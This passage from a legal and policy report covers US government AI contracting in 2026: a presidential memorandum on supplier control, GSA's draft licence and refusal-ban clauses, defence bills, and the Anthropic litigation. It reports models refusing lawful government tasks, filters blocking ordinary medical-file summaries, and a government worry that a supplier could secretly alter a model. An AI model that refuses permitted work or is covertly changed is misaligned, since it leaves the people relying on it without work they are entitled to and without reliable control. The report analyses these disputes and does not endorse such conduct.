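Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American personnel depend on. They must also ensure that no company can "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The grammar leaves it unclear whether the government could also approve a company's ability to disable a system. This could matter if the government wanted the developer to be able to shut down a malfunctioning model in an emergency.

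Agencies can meet these requirements "through contractual clauses or other means". A company forbidden by a clause to switch a system off would still be technically able to do so. If the word "capability" is taken literally, a clause would therefore not be enough, and an agency might have to run the model on its own computers, or control the cloud service and approve each update.

An "any lawful use" term deals with a different problem, because it settles which uses the contract allows. A supplier could satisfy one requirement and fail the other:

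- Anthropic's former arrangement would have failed an "any lawful use" requirement, because Anthropic banned two uses that could be lawful. But according to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not reach Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. The arrangement might therefore have met the memorandum's demand.
- OpenAI accepted all lawful purposes but runs and updates its own classifiers in the cloud. It could block a lawful use or change the system without asking, so its arrangement might not meet the memorandum's demand. OpenAI could fix this by seeking approval for important updates, but it would then lose its "full discretion".

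The two requirements overlap if a "capability to prevent use" includes a legal right. A supplier that can end a licence over a breach of its usage policy arguably has such a capability, even if it has no technical control over the software. An agency that took this view could demand that suppliers remove usage restrictions without relying on the words "any lawful use". The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, linked the provision directly to the Anthropic dispute, according to a summary from Fudan University.

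Trained refusals are harder to categorise. A model trained to decline certain requests may do so without any action by its developer after delivery, so the developer is not disabling anything. But the memorandum also calls for "steerable" AI and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. It does not specify who must have this ability. An agency could use the provision to ask for retraining, though GSA's March draft had ruled out requiring it.

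#### Ending contracts

Trump's memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The memorandum applies to national security systems at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and elsewhere, and it covers subcontractors.

Agencies may terminate a contract for default or for convenience. They can terminate for default when the supplier fails to do what it promised, and the supplier may have to pay for the consequences. Termination for convenience requires no fault, but the government normally pays for work already done. A company that met the terms of its contract but went against the memorandum in some other way would probably face termination for convenience.

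The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that one refusal in a negotiation would not be enough. But Trump did not define "conduct" or limit it to what a company does under a contract. An agency might count a company's public statements or its refusals to sign earlier contracts, although a court might reject that reading. The policies also ban ideological bias, so a company could lose its contracts over how its models answer questions as well as over control of the system.

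Agencies can grant waivers of up to one year when national security requires them, such as for an urgent operation, testing or sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. An agency that depended on an offending supplier could therefore keep using the supplier's system while finding a replacement. Section 3(b) does not specify whether the agency could renew the waiver.

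#### Limits on the government

The memorandum also bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for protecting civil liberties. The ban still allows AI analysis of lawfully bought data, which Amodei had objected to. The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

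The memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so a person who believes an agency has broken these duties cannot sue under it. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so some of the resulting rules may be secret. The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in 2024, and a later president could replace this one in the same way.

The memorandum will affect suppliers mostly through their contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicted that agencies would turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements and advised suppliers to watch for them.

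### Revising the autonomous weapons directive

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The update must promote the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not say whether the requirement for human judgment should become stricter or looser. Crowell & Moring's lawyers thought the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare.

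If the Pentagon dropped the human judgment requirement, a supplier that had accepted all lawful uses would have less reason to object to a weapon that chose its own targets. Some other limits would remain, including the law of war.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* pointed out in July that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and that people confuse supervised weapons with unsupervised ones. If a supplier bans "autonomous weapons" without defining them, the Pentagon may interpret the ban more narrowly than the supplier does. The article called for tighter definitions in the coming update.

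The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have finished one without releasing it.

### No public standard clause

Hegseth's January memorandum set a deadline of 8 July for adding standard "any lawful use" language to the Pentagon's AI contracts. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard clause by then or in the five months since. A new clause in its acquisition regulation would normally be public, as a proposed rule or a class deviation. But the Pentagon could have given contracting officers standard wording privately, and much of its work with the largest AI developers is classified.

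The agreements reached before July suggest that the Pentagon negotiated wording with each supplier instead of using a standard clause. The reported phrases include "all lawful purposes", "any lawful government purpose" and "lawful operational use", and OpenAI and Google accepted quite different rules on safeguards. The Pentagon still got much of what Hegseth wanted from its largest suppliers. Smaller contractors still have no public text to compare with their own AI suppliers' terms.

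The Pentagon did produce standard AI contract language on another subject. On 20 October John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy office, sent purchasing officials guidance on the "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" principles from Trump's July 2025 order. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three templates:

- a memorandum in which the office that needs the AI chooses which information the supplier must disclose
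- wording for solicitations, telling bidders what documents to provide
- wording for the contract itself.

Officials must follow the principles but can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. They can also expect less information from a reseller than from the company that developed the model. Harper's account doesn't mention any wording on permitted uses. The guidance came more than seven months after 11 March, OMB's deadline for agencies to update their procurement policies on these principles. The Pentagon may therefore have failed to publish an "any lawful use" clause on time because drafting was slow rather than because it changed its mind.

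### The move off Claude

In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department until the start of September, 180 days, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Palantir's Maven platform, where the military had relied heavily on Claude, had moved months earlier. The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed publicly that it finished the move.

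Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, because another company might overtake it. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had an incentive to describe the change as a success, and he gave no test results.

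An official who pays for Claude at home, speaking anonymously, said it could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, such as the ability to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The comparison therefore does not show that Claude is the better model.

The migration weakens the argument that the military needs "any lawful use" terms because it depends on one supplier. If the Pentagon can switch between several models, it can send a restricted task to a supplier that allows it. But switching away from Claude took more than six months, so having several suppliers would help in an emergency only if the Pentagon had already installed and tested their models for the same work.

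### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both protecting companies that refuse the government's terms and changing what the law allows the military to do.

Representative Sam Liccardo tried the first approach with an amendment to the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic. The amendment would have barred agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. A House committee rejected it 25 to 16, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One opponent objected that the House had not yet worked out its approach to AI and should not force one into the amendment. Under the amendment, the Pentagon could still have demanded an "any lawful use" term and bought elsewhere if a company refused.

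The main attempt at the second approach is the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. Its rules on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow a Democratic bill that the committee's Republican majority accepted (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). They also draw on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

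The committee's bill would put the weapons directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The bill would also make the Pentagon's review of new autonomous weapons a legal requirement and forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

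If Congress passed these rules, every "any lawful use" contract would permit fewer uses. The Pentagon could no longer remove the human judgment requirement by rewriting its own directive, and a supplier could object that a weapon without a shutdown control was unlawful. Anthropic's restriction would still be stricter than the law, because the committee did not ban fully autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

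The committee's limits on domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the rival Democratic bills, including ones from Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin. The bill may therefore do little to settle whether the military can use AI to analyse data it has bought about Americans.

In the House version, Representative Sara Jacobs instead secured a provision requiring policies that identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end the use of force with AI-enabled systems, according to her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA* (2026). This would give investigators a named person to question after a mistake, but would give the AI's supplier no new power to prevent one.

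Another House provision could affect licences directly. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) says the provision would give the Pentagon "government purpose rights" by default in all software supplied under its contracts, subcontracts and other agreements, "unless otherwise proven". In defence contracting, these rights generally let the government use and modify software for any government purpose. If the provision covered a commercial AI model, it could give the Pentagon rights much like those under an "any lawful use" term, and perhaps the right to retrain the model. The exception might protect developers who can show that they built their models with their own money. The Senate's version covers only noncommercial products, so it would not affect most commercial AI licences.

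In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill that would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to report security incidents within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. Developers have cited their knowledge of a model's weaknesses as a reason for keeping restrictions, and these reports would give the Pentagon some of that knowledge. Vincent's description of the bill includes no limits on the military's uses of AI.

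By 15 October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but in the Senate only a committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Lawmakers were still debating the bill's contents on 3 December, according to *The Washington Sun*, so none of its AI provisions had become law by then.

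## The revised civilian draft of June 2026

GSA dropped the "any lawful use" term from its civilian clause on 17 June 2026, when it published a second draft of GSAR 552.239-7001. The new draft limited the government's licence to the work described in each contract and removed the ban on refusals.

### Comments on the March draft

Trade associations and civil society groups both opposed the March draft. The trade associations wrote mostly about cost and feasibility, while the civil society groups wrote mostly about safeguards.

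On 20 March the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, argued that the draft might limit agencies' access to commercial AI and did not fit recent federal policy, including OMB's AI guidance (*PSC Urges Alignment with Commercial Practices*, 2026). The draft did differ from that guidance on licence scope and foreign AI.

The software trade group BSA (2026) wrote on 1 April that the terms would make it harder for the government to modernise its technology and buy low-cost commercial AI. It asked GSA to clarify the ban on foreign components, exempt more commercial products, give contractors stronger intellectual property rights and rewrite duties that companies could not carry out.

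BSA's main concern about a ban on foreign components was its effect on open-source software, which developers around the world write and share. BSA argued that nobody can trace the origin of every component, so such a ban would in effect prohibit open source. It repeated the argument in July in its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026).

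Nonprofits criticised the licence in the strongest terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had called usage policies a safeguard against tyranny, expressed "grave concerns" in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) and singled out the irrevocable licence. In a joint comment filed on 3 April, the digital rights group EFF (2026) and other civil society organisations called the licence "so open-ended that vendors will face significant difficulty complying" and said it could undermine suppliers' safety measures. They also warned that GSA's terms could deter responsible companies from working with the government, and asked GSA to substantially rewrite or strike the provisions.

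Law firms paid more attention to the refusal ban. In March, Jenner & Block had listed the ban and the licence among the biggest practical problems for contractors that use commercial AI with built-in safety filters.

Companies asked for more time and also complained about GSA's reliance on informal rulemaking. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) lists this as one of the industry's four main criticisms, along with the draft's scope, the licence and the ban on foreign components.

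Three senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, wrote to GSA's administrator on 11 June. According to BSA, they objected that the clause made prime contractors liable for AI subcontractors that had no direct contract with the government. They cited a 2025 law that limits the clauses the Pentagon can impose on commercial subcontracts. The letter probably had little effect on the new draft, because that law does not bind GSA and the draft appeared only six days later.

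### Two delays and a new text

GSA first moved the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later refresh. The extension lengthened the comment period to 28 days, still two days short of the minimum federal law sets for significant procurement rules.

In May, Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, told a contractors' conference that the agency had received a lot of feedback and now better understood which parts of the draft caused problems, according to Federal News Network's *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026).

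GSA published the new text in the Federal Register instead of attaching it to a notice for MAS contractors. It accepted comments for 47 days, until 3 August, and scheduled a public listening session for 14 July. This was much closer to formal rulemaking, but GSA did not commit to that. The agency said in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that it was gathering feedback "before taking future action", which might be a class deviation, formal rulemaking or both.

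GSA asked the public five questions about the clause's scope, the ownership and protection of data, the roles of different suppliers, the flow-down clauses, and foreign control of AI. None was about the licence or refusals.

### The new licence

The June licence, in paragraph (e)(2), was still irrevocable, royalty-free and non-exclusive. But GSA changed its scope from "any lawful Government purpose" to uses "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The licence also covered only the "commercially available features" and functions that the contract described and the work required, and it would end when the work ended.

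Suppose an agency places an order for a model to translate public notices and later wants it to scan employees' emails for leaks. Under the March draft, the agency could have gone ahead if the scanning was legal. Under the June draft, the agency would need a new or amended order, and the supplier could refuse. The request would now have to come from an agency that wanted broader rights, rather than from a supplier that wanted a narrower licence.

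Under the limit on features, an agency could not use the licence to demand a special version of the model, such as one with fewer guardrails, unless the contract provided for it.

The new wording would restrict an agency more if the order described the work precisely. An order for a general-purpose assistant for all of a department's staff might cover most of what the department lawfully does. A law enforcement agency that ordered a system "to analyse investigative data" could argue that the order covered profiling protesters from bought location records. GSA also ended the sentence on the licence's limits with "unless specified otherwise", so an agency and a supplier could still agree on broader rights, perhaps even for every lawful purpose, but they would have to write those rights into the contract, where the supplier could see them before signing.

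GSA also removed the word "lawful" from two related provisions. The March draft let agencies connect the AI system to other government systems "for any lawful Government purpose", which the June draft changed to "as necessary". The June draft also dropped the words "impacting lawful usage" from the requirement that suppliers report weaker guardrails.

### Did the refusal ban survive?

Lawyers disagreed in June about whether GSA had kept the refusal ban. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, the law firm alert of 29 June, reported that GSA had removed it, and Jenner & Block agreed. Letson and colleagues listed it among the largely unchanged provisions. *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) also treated it as still in force and advised contractors how to cope with it.

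The evidence suggests that the June draft removed the ban. Ramsden and Loring quote wording from the March draft and place the ban in paragraph (b), which contains only definitions in the June text. The March licence attached the ban to the right to enter data and receive outputs. Venable's list of the rights in the June licence includes operating the model, letting staff and contractors use it, and connecting it to other systems, with no mention of refusals.

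One June provision could still have affected some refusals. The March draft required only "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles, but the June draft required contractors to "ensure" that their models followed them. If a model summarised one party's tax plan but declined to summarise the other's, an agency could argue that the model was not neutral. Jenner & Block therefore advised contractors to check how their systems handled politically sensitive questions and to record the government-related requests that commercial models declined. An agency would find it much harder to argue that a model was not neutral if it refused to help anyone with weapons or surveillance.

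### What a usage policy could still do

GSA kept the precedence rule, so the clause would still "take precedence over conflicting provisions" in the contractor's policies and commercial agreements. The rule and much of the June text appear in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

The rule applied only where the two texts conflicted, and the narrower licence left fewer conflicts. An example of the difference is Baker Botts' hypothetical 200-person firm, which sells the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) a document-analysis tool built on another company's model.

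The model's developer forbids customers from using it to decide who receives public benefits. If VA ordered the tool only to summarise files, the licence would not cover recommending which disability claims to approve, so the ban would not conflict with the clause and would stand. If the order did include such recommendations, the licence would cover them and the clause would override the ban. The developer could avoid this by not bidding for such an order.

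The precedence rule still would not stop the developer from closing the firm's account for breaking the developer's policy. But the firm could now foresee that problem by comparing the order with the policy. Under the March draft, it would have had to guess every lawful use that VA might think of later.

The tool might also refuse to summarise a veteran's medical file because the developer's filter blocks text about self-harm. That refusal would have put the firm in breach of the March version of GSA's clause but not the June version, which did not require the model to answer and treated the filter as part of the product as sold. VA might still complain that it had ordered a tool for medical files and received one that could not read them, but that would be an ordinary dispute about whether the product matched its description. VA could guard against it by testing the tool on sample files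 before buying.

Suppliers kept more control through filters and training than through written policies. The contracted work overrode any written ban that conflicted with it, but a filter could keep operating unless the order required otherwise.

Enforcing a written policy would also have become harder. The June draft tightened the "eyes off" rules by requiring technical controls that stop people at the supplier from viewing government data during normal operations. Activity logs could not display the data either. A supplier could see that an agency was using its model but would have trouble learning what for. Automated filters could still block a forbidden request, because they do not need a person to read it.

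A supplier that learned an agency had exceeded the licence could bring a claim, but cutting off access would be risky because the supplier must keep working during a dispute. BSA also complained in July that the word "irrevocable" might prevent a supplier from suspending a customer that misused its system.

### Other changes

The June draft changed most of the provisions that companies had criticised, though not always in their favour.

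| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | MAS contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | All GSA contracts under which a large language model processes government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" their use of American models |
| AI suppliers | The contractor answers for all of them | Each supplier has duties that match its role |
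| Cost of ending a contract over bias | No limit | Limited to a percentage of the contract's value |
| Unbiased AI Principles | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Full compliance |
| Changes in an individual order | By agreement, for several paragraphs | Only with the contracting officer's written authorisation |

GSA limited the clause to large language models, so it would no longer cover, for example, a system that only recognises faces. It also exempted models that are "embedded in a common commercial product", such as a word processor, and those whose function is "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase. The March draft stated neither exemption, though it took its definition of AI from a statute that excludes common commercial products.

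The trigger was still broad in other ways. "Government data" included every prompt an official typed and every answer the model gave, and GSA did not define "processed by" or "incidental". A consultancy that used a chatbot to polish a report's grammar could probably call that use incidental, but it would have a weaker case if the chatbot analysed the agency's records and drafted most of the report. The clause now also covered GSA's contracts outside the MAS, so the June draft was relevant to some companies that could have ignored the March one.

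**American AI.** Contractors would have to maximize their use of models developed and operated by a company incorporated in the United States. No foreign government should be able to force disclosure of government data, and no company controlled by an adversary government could develop or run the core model. GSA allowed "incidental" foreign components, including open-source code and published research, if they posed no security risk and gave no foreign government control.

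This was much closer to OMB's guidance than the March ban. Baker Botts' example, a typical American model with components from laboratories around the world, would probably qualify, but the contractor might still have to investigate the components to show they were safe.

**Flow-down by role.** GSA replaced the single category of "Service Provider" with four roles, described here as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) summarises them:

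- The developer designs or trains the model, or makes it available.
- The system operator hosts and runs it, usually in the cloud.
- The system integrator adapts it to a particular use, for example by writing its instructions.
- The service provider delivers the finished product to the government's users.

Each role had its own flow-down clause, and a company that filled several roles would have to accept the clause for each. VA's hypothetical supplier would probably be both integrator and service provider. It could show that it had been careful either by putting the right clauses in its contracts with the other companies or by getting each of them to sign an attestation that it had met the requirements. The supplier would have to report any known breach to the contracting officer within 72 hours.

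The new structure relieved integrators of some duties that only a developer could perform, but small firms had no more power than before to make a developer sign anything.

A contractor would owe decommissioning costs only if it failed to fix a breach of the Unbiased AI Principles after receiving specific written notice. The government would have to explain its finding well enough for the contractor to act on it. The draft would also cap the contractor's liability at a percentage, but GSA left the figure blank for the contracting officer to fill in, so a company could not calculate its risk from the draft alone.

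GSA also deleted "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma but kept the general ban on dogmas. It confirmed that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, and it protected "Background Data", meaning the contractor's existing material, such as a reference library that the model uses.

### Why GSA dropped the term

GSA gave only general reasons. According to the alert of 29 June, it said it had substantially revised the first draft in response to comments and concerns. It said it was seeking more feedback because of "the complexity of the issue". ExecutiveGov reports that GSA also cited principles from an executive order and OMB memoranda, and said the clause was meant to address data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development.

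None of this explains why the licence was narrowed. GSA's own list of key changes, as reproduced in the same alert, mentions only "clarifying" the licensing requirements, along with contractors' responsibilities and the handling of data. That wording understates the change, which gives up a right to every lawful use. The alert includes the narrower licence in a separate list of changes that GSA had not highlighted. The alert, rather than GSA's list, is also the source for the end of the refusal ban.

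Outsiders mostly attributed the changes to the comments GSA received. "GSA listened, and it shows," said Jim Carroll of the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, in *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026). He named the narrower licence as one of the improvements. The changes support Carroll, although his association has a reason to tell its members that its lobbying worked. GSA narrowed the scope, the licence and the ban on foreign components, all of which the industry had attacked, and moved to a more open procedure.

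Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) says that the revision also took account of "other developments" in the government's use of language models, but doesn't name any. Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed twelve days before the draft appeared, is an obvious candidate. It gave the government a separate way to stop suppliers from interfering with national security systems, which may have made a civilian term seem less necessary. But GSA does not appear to have linked the revision to the memorandum, and it had probably written most of the June text before the signing.

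Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, told Federal News Network that she could "read the tension" in the draft between the administration's priorities and the work of career staff. She did not say who had wanted the "any lawful use" term or who had removed it.

The legal basis for each provision may also have mattered. GSA tightened the neutrality rules, which were backed by an executive order, and dropped the broad licence, which was not. If GSA's lawyers expected a challenge, the licence would have been one of the hardest parts of the March draft to defend.

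## What the courts decided about the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic won one of its two lawsuits over the supply chain risk designation and lost the other. On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that most of the government's measures against the company were unlawful. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain.

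Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy from another company if Anthropic refused an "any lawful use" term. The lawsuits were about what else the government could do to a company that refused. Anthropic did not challenge the term itself, so neither case tested whether the Pentagon may demand it.

| What the government did | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Demanded an "any lawful use" term | None, because Anthropic did not challenge it |
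| Chose other suppliers | None, because nobody disputed its right to do so |
| Excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's information technology under section 4713 | Lawful (D.C. Circuit) |
| Excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's national security systems under section 3252 | Unlawful (California) |
| Ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude | Unlawful (California) |
| Banned defence contractors from all business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California) |

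### Why there were two cases

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes. One of them, Section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that a company excluded under that section has 60 days to petition that court, and that no other court can review the exclusion.

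Cases under section 3252 do not go to that court, so Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a California district court, along with President Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

The two statutes also define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Congress passed it in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service had used malware on a USB drive to break into classified Pentagon networks, according to Lawfare. Section 4713 covers risks from "any person", including the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use.

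A company that openly trains its model to decline some tasks is easier to describe as a person who manipulates a product's design to deny some uses than as an adversary committing sabotage. The wording may therefore partly explain why the two results differed, but the judges also disagreed about the evidence and the Constitution.

### The California injunction

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction. It stopped the government from carrying out the section 3252 designation, the President's order and Hegseth's ban while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers by lawful means.

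Anthropic had already lost business because of the measures. Defence contractors had begun to review their use of Claude, and many wanted to end it. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what might happen to them if they stayed. The company estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they took full effect.

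The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, so it had to obey the injunction in the meantime.

On 27 August Lin granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the key facts were not in dispute. She ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and most of its claims under administrative law.

### The free speech claim

The First Amendment prohibits the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions anyway.

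The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had merely taken a position in a contract negotiation, and that this was not speech. Lin answered that a negotiation can raise matters of great public importance. She considered Amodei's public arguments about the proper limits on the government's use of AI to be protected speech.

Lin relied mostly on the government's own words to establish its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the President had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael's risk analysis cited the company's hostility in the press as a reason to consider it more dangerous. The timing supported the same conclusion, since Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for about two years without causing alarm, and the government announced its measures the day after Amodei published his refusal.

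The government replied that it would have designated Anthropic even if the company had refused the term without speaking out. Lin rejected this partly because the government's lawyers had told her the Pentagon feared that Anthropic could secretly alter its model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed the risk, and Lin concluded that the refusal alone could not explain the designation.

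This inference is open to question, because the refusal may have been what first made the Pentagon distrust Anthropic, even if signing later would not have restored that trust. Hegseth's post also accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, which is a complaint about its contract terms. Lin interpreted the posts as mainly a response to public pressure, partly because the private talks had stayed respectful.

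The government has more freedom to respond to speech by its employees and contractors than to speech by the general public. In cases involving employees and contractors, courts balance the speaker's rights against the government's need to get its work done. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending contracts. She added that the government would have lost under it anyway.

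### The due process claim

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. Damage to a company's reputation is not enough by itself, but the company has a claim if it also loses a legal right, such as the right to compete for government work. Lin cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which found that Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", had lost a protected interest.

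The government can act first in an emergency, for example by freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group moves it. Lin found no emergency in Anthropic's case.

Lin also thought advance notice could have prevented a mistake, because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's claim that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the summary judgment, the government no longer defended that claim and argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes. Lin did not consider that risk urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

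### The statutory claims

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was the easiest measure to strike down, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. The government asked Lin to treat the ban as having no legal effect. She refused, since Hegseth had never withdrawn it and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly denying contracts to companies that ignored it.

The section 3252 designation failed because Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk. Lin wrote that the law targets covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly argued for a contract term. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings outsiders cannot fully inspect. That left the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic as the only basis for the designation. Lin wrote that a technology supplier does not become a potential adversary when it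 "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the required discussion of milder measures. One obvious option was to remove Claude through ordinary purchasing powers, and Anthropic had offered to help with the removal.

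Lin found several signs that national security was a pretext:

- Michael wrote his analysis one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.
- On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates.
- The government cited a leaked memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's Pentagon safeguards "safety theater". The press published it on 4 March, after Hegseth had made his decision.
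- In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company was offering for cybersecurity work. News reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

The last of these is awkward for the government, because the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon. But an agency might reasonably want a supplier's help finding software flaws while refusing to depend on that supplier in combat.

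Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the other case, agreed with Lin that national security should not end judicial review. But he thought she gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its system.

### What Lin ordered

Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction against the government and to have the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order set aside. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause because the government had already obeyed her March injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

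Lin also found that eight civilian agencies, including GSA, the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they stopped using Anthropic's products on the President's order. She rejected the same claim against five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision.

Anthropic lost outright on its claim that the President had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not proved this. She objected to the order because it punished speech and gave the company no hearing, so she left open whether a president could issue a similar order for a legitimate reason and with fair notice.

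### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

The D.C. Circuit considered only the section 4713 designation. Anthropic asked the court to suspend the designation until it had decided the case, and on 8 April three judges refused. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in a database of lawsuits, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against the harm of a suspension, which would mean judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict".

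The judges had not yet decided who was right, but they agreed to hear the case quickly. They said the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk and as an urgent national security interest, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. In the meantime, the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic under section 4713, despite Lin's injunction against the other measures.

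The same judges heard arguments on 19 May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

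### The majority's reasoning

On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk covered by the act, and the D.C. Circuit summarised that support in three points:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent it from performing certain tasks. It has disabled help with making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, for example. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles such as weighing helpfulness against avoiding harm.
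- These restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".
- A dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. The Pentagon was left unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

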